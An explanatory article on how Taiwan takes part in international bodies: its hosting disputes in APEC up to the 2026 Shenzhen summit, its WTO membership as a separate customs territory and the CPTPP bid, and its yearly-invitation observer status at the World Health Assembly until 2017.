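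In September 2026 Beijing treated two Taiwanese ministers differently. Labour minister Hung Sun-han attended a meeting in Nanjing and said afterwards that his hosts had treated him well and had not "belittled" him, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China* (2026). But Beijing prevented economics minister Kung Ming-hsin from attending a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, and a Taiwanese official later said that China had cited political reasons. The 1991 limits, whatever they are, don't seem to explain this decision, since in 2001 Beijing had insisted on an official responsible for economic affairs.

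### An invitation by email

On 2 November 2026, 16 days before the summit, Lin Chia-lung confirmed that China had sent Taiwan's invitation by email instead of having an envoy deliver it. His ministry protested, but he said Taiwan would not give up its right to attend (謝, 2026, *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*). Taiwan was about to hold local elections, and an opposition legislator warned the government not to use the dispute in the campaign.

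The complaint about the emailed invitation was weaker than it first appeared. The invitation used *Zhonghua Taibei*, Taiwan's agreed name in Chinese, despite early reports that Beijing had downgraded the name. Hung noted that hosts have always emailed invitations to ministers' meetings, but said that leaders' meetings follow a different procedure (李, 2026, *APEC邀請函涉矮化 洪申翰拿電郵：部長會議與領袖峰會性質不同*). 魯 points out that APEC's guidelines don't require anyone to deliver a leaders' invitation by hand. To prove discrimination, Taipei would have had to show that China invited other members in some other way, and Taiwan's premier said he did not know how the others had received their invitations.

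A late invitation would have been a better ground for complaint. The guidelines ask hosts to invite all members at least eight weeks before a meeting, so the deadline for this summit was 23 September. Without the date of the email, it is hard to tell whether Beijing met it.

Taipei also called for a written guarantee that it would take part on an equal basis, although it had announced written assurances a year earlier. Beijing responded publicly by restating its conditions. A spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office said Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the relevant APEC memorandum and established practice, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). China's foreign ministry said much the same on 11 November.

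The wording let Beijing tell its public that Taiwan was attending under the one-China principle, and let Taipei attend without agreeing to that. On 12 November Lai introduced his envoy, Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, who had represented Taiwan at the 2007 summit in Australia. Lai said that Taiwan was taking part on the principle that all members interact on an "equal basis" (AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). His spokesperson said that Taiwan would demand immediate correction of any unfair treatment.

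### Stan Shih in Shenzhen

Shih flew to Shenzhen on 18 November and promised to "engage actively" with the other economies, according to Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). Xi chaired the two-day meeting, where the 21 members adopted a declaration called the Shenzhen Outlook. Shih was back in Taiwan on 19 November.

The next day, a Taiwanese official listed what Taipei regarded as improper treatment during the year, including Kung's exclusion from Guangzhou and the delivery and format of the summit invitation, according to Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026). The official did not explain what was wrong with the format. Taipei and Beijing had held 17 rounds of talks on Taiwan's participation since November 2024. The official also said more than 400 Taiwanese representatives, from over 25 ministries and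 agencies, had travelled to China for APEC meetings that year.

Kung's exclusion was the most serious incident on the list because Beijing overrode Taiwan's choice of delegate, which the hosting guidelines leave to each member. The emailed invitation was less serious because the person invited could still attend. But Taiwan still had 400 delegates taking part, which is a lot for a government whose president Beijing refuses to talk to, and it would have lost far more by staying away in protest.

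Taiwanese scholars said the visit went smoothly but involved little diplomatic contact. Chang Wu-ueh said it had been difficult to arrange greetings and handshakes with other leaders. Chang Teng-chi of National Taiwan University was harsher, saying, "Form was substance, and substance was hollow."

Taipei insists that Beijing's conduct in 2026 did not set a precedent. 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026) reports that a member of the delegation called the invitation a special case. Taipei's position is understandable, because the ban on its presidents seems to have become a rule largely through repetition. But Taipei had itself relied on precedent when it asked Beijing to repeat the arrangements of 2014.

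### A permanent member and a temporary host

Beijing cannot easily remove Taiwan from APEC. Members act by consensus, so an expulsion decided in the usual way would need Taiwan's agreement. The Central American Parliament, by contrast, needed only a vote to remove Taiwan. Taiwan also has a say in admitting new APEC members and choosing hosts.

The host, however, largely controls how much a member can use its membership in a given year. It issues the invitations and badges, runs the registration system, arranges seating and security, and usually chairs the main meetings. It also decides who may enter its territory, and a member whose delegates cannot get visas can neither attend nor withhold its consent at the meeting. Taiwan has a further difficulty when China hosts, because it has no resident officials there to sort out problems. Its delegation had to arrange everything from Taipei.

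The hosting guidelines offer little protection because they carry no penalties and their drafters did not mean them to be "overly prescriptive". Taipei said in May 2026 that it would present its memorandum to the APEC Secretariat if China interfered. It also asked friendly governments for support. These steps may embarrass a host, but they can't get a minister into a meeting that is about to start.

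Taipei had the most bargaining power before the members agreed to let China host. Once Beijing had secured the hosting role, Taipei had to rely on promises. Taipei could have withheld its consent in 2024, but it would have risked being the only member to do so. A better safeguard would be for members to agree beforehand on what happens if a host turns away a delegate, such as moving the meeting or letting the delegate take part remotely with full rights.

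The leaders' meeting rotates among members, which limits how much a host can obstruct Taiwan's participation. China has hosted it three times, in 2001, 2014 and 2026, and other members issued the visas in other years. If China always hosted, Taiwan's permanent membership would be worth considerably less.

### How much depends on APEC being weak

APEC's decisions need every member's agreement, and its declarations are not legally binding. The EyeShenzhen handbook describes only a political and moral responsibility to carry them out. This made Taiwan easier to admit. Joining did not require a treaty between states, so other governments could accept Taiwan as an equal without deciding whether it had the legal capacity to make one.

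APEC also decides by consensus. Beijing can block any decision it dislikes, so it need not fear that the other members will vote to raise Taiwan's status. Taiwan has the same power. When the members cannot agree, the host can still publish a statement in its own name, as Papua New Guinea did in 2018.

Because the declarations are not binding, missing the 2001 leaders' meeting did Taiwan limited harm. It lost a day of conversations and a say in the text, but no legal duty was imposed on it without its consent. Missing a meeting of a body that allocated money or set binding rules would have done much more harm, and a hostile host would have had more reason to keep Taiwan out.

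Taiwan's seat in APEC still has some value. Beijing would hardly have proposed observer status for Taiwan in 1991 if full membership had meant nothing, and Taipei would hardly have gone through 17 rounds of talks to protect it. But APEC has needed the word "economy" only to settle who may take part. A body with binding rules also needs a category of member that can owe legal duties and demand that others perform theirs.

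## Membership as a separate customs territory in the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits separate customs territories as members. Members have obligations to one another on tariffs and trade rules, and can bring legal proceedings against a member that breaks them. Taiwan has been a full member since 1 January 2002, as "the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". WTO documents usually shorten this to "Chinese Taipei".

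Taiwan's full name in the WTO, the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", is clumsy but accurate. Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu are smaller island groups that Taipei governs, so the name covers the places where Taiwanese officials collect customs duties. It also leaves out the word "China".

### Who controls the tariffs

Article XII of the agreement that founded the WTO (1994) opens membership to states and to any separate customs territory that has "full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations" and over the other matters the agreements cover. A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs or other trade regulations for a substantial part of its trade with other places. Taiwan sets its own tariffs and negotiates its own trade terms, so it qualifies without anyone having to decide whether it is a state. An explanatory note at the end of the agreement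 extends the word "country" to customs territories, so clauses written for countries also apply to them.

The test suits trade agreements because many of a member's promises concern goods crossing its border, and only the government that runs the border can keep those promises. Beijing has never set Taiwan's tariffs, so it could not have offered to cut them.

The idea of admitting separate customs territories is older than the dispute over Taiwan's seat at the UN. It comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO later replaced. During the negotiations, a subcommittee considered three British territories that ran their own trade policy: Burma, Ceylon and Southern Rhodesia. Britain supplied details of their autonomy and declared that they could carry out everything in the treaty, and the subcommittee recommended admitting them as full parties. The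 WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, explains that the drafters called the parties "governments" rather than "states" so that governments without full sovereignty could join.

A territory could qualify if it was autonomous in practice. According to a companion WTO chapter, *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, the drafters wanted to know whether a territory had the right "de jure and/or de facto" (in law, in fact or both) to act for itself. In 1961 India asked about the colonies that Portugal called its overseas provinces. GATT's executive secretary answered that the parties were concerned with the trading arrangements for these places "and not their status in international law".

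GATT had two routes for such territories. Under Article XXVI, the state responsible for a territory could declare it autonomous, and the territory then became a party automatically. By 1995, 63 of the 128 parties had joined this way, many of them newly independent colonies. Britain sponsored Hong Kong in 1986, and Portugal later did the same for Macau. Taiwan could hardly use this route. The obvious sponsor would have been Beijing, which was not a party itself, and its sponsorship would have implied that it was responsible for Taiwan.

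Article XXXIII of GATT let a government apply on behalf of a customs territory and negotiate its own terms without a sponsor, and Taipei chose this route. Article XXXIII did not require China to be a party first, but *Taiwan's Application to GATT Will Go to Working Party* (Raghavan, 1992) reported that some people at GATT thought Taiwan could enter, even by this route, only if China was already a party. The WTO's Article XII later removed most of the doubt by letting the territory itself join.

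Curaçao, a Caribbean island within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, has also applied for its own membership as a separate customs territory, according to a review of accessions kept by WITA (2021), an American trade association.

### The bargain of September 1992

The Republic of China was one of GATT's original parties but withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland. Beijing never accepted that withdrawal, and in 1986 it asked to "resume" China's place. When Taipei applied in January 1990, it sought membership only for the islands it governed, not the return of the old seat.

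The application then stalled for more than two years. Beijing argued that Taiwan's entry would violate Chinese sovereignty and pressed other governments to block it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Western Nations Open Way for Taiwan to Join GATT* (1992). Beijing at first objected even though Taiwan had applied as a customs territory, and the two sides also disagreed about the name. They settled on "Chinese Taipei" in late summer 1992. On 11 September, China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said Beijing no longer opposed the application.

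On 29 September the chairman of the GATT Council, the Indian ambassador B. K. Zutshi, read out the terms. All parties, he said, had acknowledged the view that there was only one China, "as expressed in" Resolution 2758. Many of them agreed with Beijing that Taiwan should not join before China, and some did not. He then announced a consensus on three points:

- A working party, the committee that negotiates an applicant's terms, would carry on with China's application.
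- A new working party would examine Taiwan's.
- The Council should "give full consideration to all views expressed", in particular the view that it should adopt China's terms before examining the report on Taiwan's.

The last point, that China must go first, was less strict than people usually remember. Zutshi asked the Council to give weight to that view, but also noted that it should examine the two reports independently. Governments nevertheless treated it as a rule. The Irish government, for example, told its parliament (Oireachtas, 1994) that the parties had agreed to adopt China's protocol before taking up Taiwan's.

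Beijing was not a GATT party and had no vote, but it could set conditions on Taiwan's accession because the Council worked by consensus and many of its members sided with Beijing. Formally, an accession needed the approval of only two-thirds of the parties. The same gap between law and practice survives in the WTO, where the treaty requires a two-thirds majority but, according to the WTO's *Accessions* page, all members must agree on the terms. Western governments could perhaps have forced a vote for Taiwan, but they would have risked losing it and damaging their relations with China.

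Beijing had its own reasons to agree. Work on its application had almost stopped after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. SUNS (1992), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that Beijing let Taiwan's application proceed in return for renewed work on its own. Beijing also seems to have hoped that Western eagerness to admit Taiwan's large economy would speed up its own entry.

The order in which China and Taiwan joined mattered for more than prestige, because existing members negotiate an applicant's terms. If Taiwan had joined first, its officials could have sat in the working party on China and made demands, which for Beijing would have been close to asking Taipei's permission. The risk for Taipei was that China would join first and then obstruct Taiwan's entry.

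### Nine years of waiting

The Council immediately invited Taiwan to attend as an observer, and Taiwan's delegation spoke at the November meeting, according to GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1992). Taiwan's working party first met two days later.

American officials expected Taiwan's admission to take about two years, but it took more than nine. The working party on Taiwan's accession met seven times by the end of 1994 and only four times after that, according to its report, published by the WTO. One gap between meetings lasted from May 1999 to September 2001. Some of the delay had ordinary causes, such as the switch from GATT to the WTO in 1995 and Taiwan's separate talks with each major trading partner. But Taiwan was readier to join than China. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Bring China and Taiwan into the World Trade Organization*, written before either had joined, urged Washington not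 to let Beijing's sensitivities delay negotiations with Taipei.

The two applications finished almost together. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that negotiators settled China's terms in mid-September 2001 and then turned to the last problems with Taiwan's. Taiwan's working party held its final meeting on 18 September. Ministers meeting in Doha approved China's membership on 10 November and Taiwan's on 11 November. China became a member on 11 December, and Taiwan three weeks later.

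These dates protected Taiwan by keeping China from voting on its application. China had to come first, but its membership did not begin until a month after the approvals. The promise about the order delayed Taiwan's entry by several years and came with language about one China that Taipei would not have chosen, but it did not reduce the rights Taiwan received. Compared with other bargains with Beijing, this was a good one, though it depended on other governments wanting both applicants.

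### A vote and a list of promises

Each WTO member has one vote, whatever its size or status, but members rarely vote because they decide by consensus. A proposal passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects, so Taiwan can block a decision. In November 2007 it held up the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeal court because one of them, Zhang Yuejiao, was Chinese and Taiwan questioned whether she would be impartial. It dropped its objection about a week later.

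The right to object can give a WTO member considerable power. At the WTO's conference of ministers in March 2026, Brazil and Turkey alone blocked an agreement to extend the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

Membership also required Taiwan to cut tariffs, open its markets and bring its laws into line with WTO rules, and it cannot go back on these commitments just because a trading partner has offended it. In return, it can insist that other members keep theirs, including governments that do not recognise Taiwan and would never sign a treaty with the "Republic of China". Members of APEC, where Taiwan is a "member economy", cannot enforce commitments against one another.

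### Taiwan against India

India had promised in its WTO schedule, the list of maximum tariffs that each member files, to charge no duty on a range of telecommunications goods. In 2017 it began charging duties anyway, and by 2018 the rate on mobile phones was 20 per cent. Taiwan, which makes a lot of electronics, opened a case in September 2019. Japan and the European Union brought similar cases.

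A complainant must first ask for consultations. These failed, and in 2020 members set up a panel of trade experts to hear the case. India argued that its promise went no further than the Information Technology Agreement, a 1996 deal to abolish tariffs on computers and similar goods, and did not cover products invented later. It also said it had made a mistake when moving its schedule to newer product codes, and that this released it from the promise.

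The panel rejected both arguments in April 2023. It held that India's obligation came from its own schedule, regardless of what the 1996 deal covered, and that India had enough warning of a possible error to check the new text before accepting it. Most of the duties that Taiwan complained about therefore broke India's commitments.

Taiwan still did not get an enforceable ruling. WTO members normally adopt a panel's report almost automatically, but not while an appeal is pending, and the appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. India appealed against the reports in favour of Japan and the EU. In Taiwan's case, the two sides instead asked members to postpone adoption while they looked for a settlement, and they repeated the request several times through 2023 and 2024. Taiwan's status had little to do with this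 outcome, since Japan and the EU did not get enforceable rulings either.

Taiwan won an earlier case against Canada. The two had no diplomatic relations, but WTO members don't need them to bring a case against each other. Canada had put anti-dumping duties, which are meant to offset unfairly low export prices, on steel pipe from Taiwan. Two of the producers had undercut fair prices by less than 2 per cent, and at that level WTO rules require an investigation to end. In December 2016 a panel ruled for Taiwan on that point. Neither side appealed, and Canada later changed its law.

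### What to call the mission

Taiwan's status is harder to defend outside the legal texts. Part of the 1992 statement dealt with its Geneva office. Taiwan's delegates would have the same terms of representation as Hong Kong's and Macau's, with no implications for sovereignty, and the Swiss would treat the office in the same way, according to SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992).

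After joining, Taipei called its office a "permanent mission", as states do. Beijing objected, and in 2003 the WTO's director-general, Supachai Panitchpakdi, asked Taipei to consider a title more like Hong Kong's, which is "economic and trade office". Taipei refused. The argument then spread to the WTO's directory of delegates and the diplomatic ranks printed next to the names of Taiwanese staff.

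Beijing had a case, because the 1992 terms put Taiwan alongside two territories that were then colonies. But Taipei could answer that the WTO's agreement does not distinguish between members that are states and members that are not. The quarrel took up the time of diplomats who had gone to Geneva to work on trade, but it did not affect Taiwan's right to speak or vote.

### Six years over some names

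The Agreement on Government Procurement is an optional WTO treaty whose parties let one another's companies bid for certain public contracts. When Taiwan entered the WTO, it promised to join the agreement, and negotiators settled most of the commercial terms early.

The difficulty was the list each party has to provide of the public bodies whose contracts it will open. Taiwan's list included its presidential office and ministries, some with names that suggest a national government. China objected, and although it was only an observer in the procurement committee, the parties were unwilling to go ahead. Meanwhile, Taiwanese companies had no right under the treaty to bid for public contracts in the United States, Europe or Japan, and foreign companies had no such right in Taiwan.

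The WTO's Committee on Government Procurement approved Taiwan's entry into the Government Procurement Agreement on 9 December 2008, a few months after Ma Ying-jeou became president and relations with Beijing improved. The decision included disclaimers that the names and terms in Taiwan's documents had no implications for sovereignty. The agreement took effect for Taiwan on 15 July 2009.

The disclaimers did not reduce Taiwan's access to contracts, so accepting them was a small concession. The parties could presumably have written them in 2003, but the change by 2008 was that Beijing would accept them, even though China was not a party and had no formal say.

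### China and Taiwan as fellow members

Article XIII allows a WTO member to refuse to apply the agreements to another member, provided it does so when one of them joins. Neither China nor Taiwan did this, so each owes the other the same treatment it owes any other member. In more than twenty years, however, neither has taken the other before a dispute panel.

Taiwan and China have used WTO procedures that are milder than a lawsuit. In late 2002 their officials met in Geneva to discuss China's restrictions on steel imports. In 2021 China banned Taiwanese pineapples and then two other fruits, saying it had found pests. Taiwan raised the bans in the WTO committee that deals with food safety and plant health, where members can question a measure without suing over it.

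Beijing has generally preferred to handle trade disputes with Taiwan under its own law rather than through the WTO. In April 2023 its commerce ministry opened an investigation into Taiwan's ban on about 2,500 products from the mainland, and in December it ruled that the ban was a trade barrier. Taipei offered to discuss the matter under WTO procedures. Beijing instead withdrew some of the tariff cuts it had given Taiwan in a 2010 cross-strait trade agreement signed by two semi-official bodies.

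Both have reasons to hold back. A formal case would put Beijing and Taipei on equal terms before a panel, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim that trade across the strait is a domestic matter. Taipei would like the equality but might well lose a case about its own ban, because the WTO's basic rule forbids members to treat one member's goods worse than another's. Beijing can also punish Taiwanese exporters before a panel can help them.

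### The visas for Yaoundé

In March 2026 Taiwan missed a WTO ministerial conference for the first time since joining. Cameroon, the host, had issued the delegation visas that gave its nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". Taipei announced on 20 March that it would not attend. In its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), Taiwan's WTO delegation called the wording incompatible with full membership and warned that any member could fall victim to a host's politics in the same way.

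Cameroon then offered a visa exemption document that left out nationality, which might have solved the problem. But it misspelled some of the delegates' names and listed nearly all of them as female, according to ARY News' *Taiwan to skip WTO conference after labelled 'Province of China'* (2026). Only one person's details were completely right. Taiwan's representative in Geneva decided there was no time for another correction before the long journey, and nobody went.

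The opposition legislator Ma Wen-chun asked why the one delegate with correct papers had not gone alone. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung accepted much of the criticism and said that Taiwan should in future "participate under protest" (周, 2026, *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議 林佳龍：未來要在「抗議中參與」*). Taipei did this at the Asian Development Bank in 1988, and it is probably the better policy, because under the consensus rule an absent member cannot object. By missing the conference, Taiwan lost its power to block any decision there.

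Taiwan had stronger legal protection here than it has as a member of APEC. The WTO's agreement requires every member to give other members' representatives the privileges they need to do their work independently. Taiwan could in theory bring a case against Cameroon on that basis, but a panel takes a year or more and the conference lasted only a few days. The harm from Taiwan's absence was limited because the WTO does most of its business in Geneva, where Taiwan has a permanent office and does not depend on a new host every year.

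### Trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore

Once Taiwan had a legal identity in the WTO, other governments could use that identity in their own agreements with it. New Zealand signed an economic cooperation agreement with Taiwan in July 2013, and Singapore signed an economic partnership agreement that November. Both use Taiwan's full WTO name. Representatives of each side's unofficial office signed them, as AIT and TECRO do for agreements between Taiwan and the United States. Both are full trade deals with binding obligations, and neither required New Zealand or Singapore to recognise Taiwan as a state.

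Taiwan had been in the WTO for more than ten years before it signed trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore, so the name alone did not make them possible. It probably helped that Beijing had signed its own trade agreement with Taipei in 2010 and was on good terms with President Ma. New Zealand and Singapore also had trade deals with China by then, so neither was giving Taiwan something it had denied to Beijing.

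Since then other governments have mostly chosen narrower arrangements. Britain set up an "enhanced trade partnership" with Taiwan in 2023 and added agreements on digital trade, investment and energy in 2025. Canada and Taiwan negotiated a trade cooperation framework but had still not signed it in October 2026, when President Lai called for progress, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai calls for progress on unsigned Taiwan-Canada trade framework* (2026).

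### The queue for the CPTPP

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade pact among 12 economies, including Japan, Canada, Australia, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. It removes most tariffs between members and sets detailed rules on areas such as state-owned companies and digital trade. Like the WTO, it is open to any "State or separate customs territory". Taiwan applied under its WTO name on 22 September 2021, six days after China.

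Five years later, CPTPP members had still not set up a working group to negotiate with Taiwan. On 27 November 2026 the pact's governing commission created such groups for the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, and promised to finish soon with Uruguay, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). All four had applied after Taiwan. At the same meeting, members agreed on a platform for cooperating against economic coercion, which many of them fear from Beijing if they admit Taiwan.

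Taiwan is eligible to join the CPTPP. Its envoy in New Zealand argued in September that it has the capacity to join and would make supply chains safer, according to 高 (2026), in *歐江安：台灣具備加入CPTPP的能力、能為印太建構更安全供應鏈*. SETN's *日媒揭「中國因素」阻礙台灣加入CPTPP！日學者：台灣充分滿足各項條件* relays a newspaper report that attributes the delay to China and cites a Japanese academic who also says Taiwan fully meets the conditions. Korea Pro's *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable* (2026) notes that all 12 members must approve a newcomer, so one reluctant government is enough to keep Taiwan out.

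Michael Reilly, a former British representative in Taipei, argued in Newtalk's *台灣申入CPTPP 專家：爭取海外支持也需確保國內共識* (2026) that CPTPP members trade too little with Taiwan, and have too much other urgent business, to risk retaliation from Beijing. He also suggested that members may doubt whether a later Taiwanese government would still want to join. They had a new reason to worry about this after Costa Rica, which had finished its negotiations and was about to sign, withdrew in late October, partly because its farmers objected.

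Some people in Taiwan doubt that the government is serious about joining the CPTPP. In an opinion column, *爭取加入CPTPP根本就是一個假議題*, 陳 (2026) called the bid a false issue and asked whether Taipei would admit Chinese electric cars and telecommunications equipment without discrimination if China joined too. The question is reasonable, given how many Chinese products Taiwan still bans. But it doesn't explain the delay, because members have not yet reached the stage of asking Taiwan what it would open.

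Vietnam, which chaired the pact in 2026, has publicly supported China's entry. The columnist also asked whether Taipei would accept if Vietnam and China proposed to admit both applicants a month apart, as in the WTO, with Taiwan under the name "China, Taiwan".

Even setting aside the question of Taiwan's name, the WTO's approach of admitting China first and Taiwan straight after would be much riskier for Taiwan in the CPTPP. In 1992 Western governments wanted both economies in GATT, so linking the two applications helped both. Several CPTPP members doubt that China could meet the pact's rules on subsidies and state-owned companies, so if Taiwan has to wait for China, it may wait indefinitely. If China did join first, it could veto Taiwan's application. China couldn't do this in the WTO because ministers in Doha approved Taiwan one day after China, before China had a vote. Taiwan would need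 all 12 CPTPP members to agree on a similar timetable in advance, and in late 2026 they had not agreed even to start talks.

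## Observer by yearly invitation at the World Health Assembly

Taiwan's memberships in APEC and the WTO have no end date. From 2009 to 2016, Taiwan also attended the World Health Assembly as an observer, but it needed a new invitation letter each year from the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The assembly is the annual meeting of WHO's member states. In 2017 the director-general did not send a letter, and Taiwan has not attended since.

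WHO's constitution does not provide for observers, so the status rests mostly on practice. Herington and Lee (2014) distinguish three kinds of observer in *The limits of global health diplomacy*. The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, observes as a non-member state. Palestinian representatives observe under an assembly resolution. Others, such as the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, attend at the director-general's annual invitation, as Taiwan did.

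A yearly invitation is safe enough for the Red Cross because no government campaigns against it, but China opposes Taiwan's presence. The director-general could end Taiwan's observer status by not sending another invitation, whereas ending the Holy See's standing status would require a decision.

### Twelve failed bids

The Republic of China was one of WHO's first members. In May 1972 the assembly gave the ROC's place to the PRC in Resolution 25.1, which closely follows the wording of Resolution 2758. For the next 25 years Taipei made little effort to return. Ping-Kuei Chen recounts in *Universal Participation Without Taiwan* (2018) that Taiwanese doctors were the first to lobby, and that their government replied it did not need WHO's professional help.

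The government changed its mind in 1997, largely because it wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. The assembly's rules also allowed an observer whose legal status was unsettled. Every year until 2008, Taiwan's diplomatic allies asked the assembly to discuss admitting it. Taipei first used the name "Republic of China (Taiwan)", and later "Taiwan" and "health authorities of Taiwan". In 2007 it asked for full membership.

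Taiwan's early bids for observer status failed. Members voted 128 to 19 against taking up the question in 1997 and 133 to 25 against in 2004. *Germany supports Taiwan's participation in the WHA as an observer* (Talmon, 2020) reports that in 1997 even the United States endorsed Beijing's view that only the Chinese government could apply on Taiwan's behalf. The United States began supporting Taiwan's bids in 2001 and Japan in 2003, but few other governments followed.

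### SARS and the 2005 understanding

The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a lung disease, gave Taiwan its best argument for taking part in WHO. SARS infected at least 346 people in Taiwan and killed 73, and the authorities quarantined about 150,000. WHO sent experts 50 days after Taiwan asked for help, a delay Ping-Kuei Chen attributes to the lack of authorisation from China. European Union members then began to call for an arrangement to let Taiwan into WHO's technical meetings.

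WHO made that arrangement with Beijing. On 14 May 2005, its director-general and China's health minister signed an unpublished memorandum of understanding on contacts with Taiwan. *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access* (Drun and Glaser, 2022) reprints a leaked memo from July 2005 in which WHO explained to staff how to apply the memorandum. Taiwan's foreign ministry helped fund the report.

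Under the memo, a WHO unit that wanted a Taiwanese expert at a technical meeting had to ask a designated official at headquarters at least five weeks ahead. If the official thought the request justified, it went to China's mission in Geneva, and China's health ministry had two weeks to agree or refuse. The unit could send a written invitation only after the ministry agreed. The expert then attended in a personal capacity, under the label "Taiwan, China", and could not hold the rank of director-general or higher in Taiwan.

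WHO's lawyers told staff not to write "Republic of China" or "Taiwan" when addressing an invitation to a Taiwanese expert. "Taiwan, China" might have discouraged the expert from coming, so staff were to give only the city and preferably send a fax. The lawyers also told staff not to hold technical meetings that anyone could attend without screening.

In an emergency, WHO had to consult Beijing, but the director-general could then decide to send experts. On paper, that dealt with the cause of the 50-day delay. Drun and Glaser say the understanding gave Beijing a veto over when Taiwanese experts could take part. That is accurate for ordinary meetings but overstates Beijing's power in emergencies.

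Taiwan's health minister protested that WHO had signed its memorandum with China without Taiwan's agreement, according to UNPO (2005), an organisation for unrepresented peoples. The United States had been more closely involved than Taiwan. *Cables show US' role in WHO-China MOU* (Shih, 2011) describes leaked cables in which American diplomats reported "considerable effort" in the negotiations and repeatedly urged Taiwan's government not to make the text public.

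### How the invitation came about

Relations between Taipei and Beijing improved after Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008. His party, the Kuomintang, accepted what it calls the 1992 Consensus, a tacit understanding that there is one China and that each side defines it in its own way. Beijing has never endorsed separate definitions, but it tolerated Ma's version for the sake of dialogue.

The first result concerned the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules for reporting and containing outbreaks that may cross borders. In January 2009 Taiwan's disease control agency received a letter from Bernard Kean, the same official who had vetted requests under the 2005 memo. He offered five measures, which Taiwan Centers for Disease Control's *WHO agrees to include Taiwan in the implementation of IHR* (2009) sets out:

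- WHO would accept a contact point in Taiwan.
- WHO's own contact point would communicate with it directly.
- Taiwan would get a password to the secure website where WHO shares information about outbreaks.
- In an international health emergency in Taiwan, WHO would send experts and invite Taiwanese representatives to its emergency committee.
- Taiwan could propose an expert for WHO's roster.

The agency's director welcomed the offer but said it was no replacement for a seat at the assembly. Director-General Margaret Chan later invited Taiwan's health authorities, on 28 April, to observe the assembly as "Chinese Taipei".

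Talmon reports that Beijing had consented to the invitation. Taiwan's health minister said at the time that he had dealt directly with WHO and that China had not been involved, but this is hard to believe because the invitation is difficult to explain without Beijing's consent. Taipei had campaigned for twelve years to win over a majority of WHO's members and had never come close. It got the seat without a majority once Beijing stopped objecting.

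### What the delegation could do

Taiwan's health minister led the delegation and sat behind a "Chinese Taipei" nameplate. WHO addressed him as "Minister of Health", which Ma said put him on an equal footing with China's minister. The delegation could contribute to discussions but not vote.

Taipei had hoped the seat would lead to others, but it led to very few. The Taipei Times reported that in January 2010 WHO refused to let Taiwan observe its Executive Board, which discusses the assembly's agenda months ahead. Taiwan also had no place in WHO's Western Pacific office, which covers many of its neighbours. In Scoop's *WHO: Cooperation By Professional Participation*, Taiwan complained that it still had to apply separately for each technical meeting and got little notice.

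### The leaked memo on naming

In May 2011, a week before Taiwan's third assembly, the opposition legislator Kuan Bi-ling released a confidential WHO memo from the previous September. In it, the director-general's office told staff that the correct name in work on the health regulations was "Taiwan Province of China". Staff had to list information about Taiwan under China and, if asked, say that Taiwan's status within WHO had not changed. According to *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR* (Chao, 2011), the office added that Taiwan, as a province, could not be a party to the regulations. The office based WHO's contacts with Taipei on an arrangement that China's mission had communicated to Chan.

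WHO confirmed that the memo was genuine, which meant it had been using "Chinese Taipei" in the assembly hall and "Taiwan Province of China" in its own paperwork. Kuan called the other names "a sham", and legislators from her Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) demanded a boycott. The government decided to attend the assembly and complain there. The Taipei Times reported that Shen Lyu-shun, a deputy foreign minister, defended the seat because it let Taiwan speak under a name that was "sort of acceptable".

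Health minister Chiu Wen-ta delivered a written protest in Geneva, reproduced in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Health Minister's Protest Letter to WHO* (2011). He argued that Kean's letter of 2009 and Taiwan's reply were a binding exchange, and that in 2009 WHO had asked for a contact point "in Taipei", without mentioning a province. His point about what WHO had offered was reasonable. WHO had not kept to the wording of the exchange, which was the closest thing Taiwan had to its Lausanne agreement with the International Olympic Committee.

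### From the letter of 2016 to no letter in 2017

In January 2016 Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP, who had criticised the WHO arrangement as opposition leader. Chan's invitation that year came late and was the first to mention the one-China principle. She wrote that she was inviting the delegation "in line with" the principle, as reflected in Resolutions 2758 and 25.1. According to Drun and Glaser, commentators in China said this was a signal to Tsai that the invitations would stop if she did not accept the 1992 Consensus.

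Taiwan attended anyway. Tsai, who had just taken office, promised in her inaugural address to keep the status quo with China but did not accept the Consensus. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that Chan, who had invited Taiwan eight times, sent no invitation in 2017, and that the assembly refused to discuss the matter. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported that WHO also denied passes to Taiwanese journalists.

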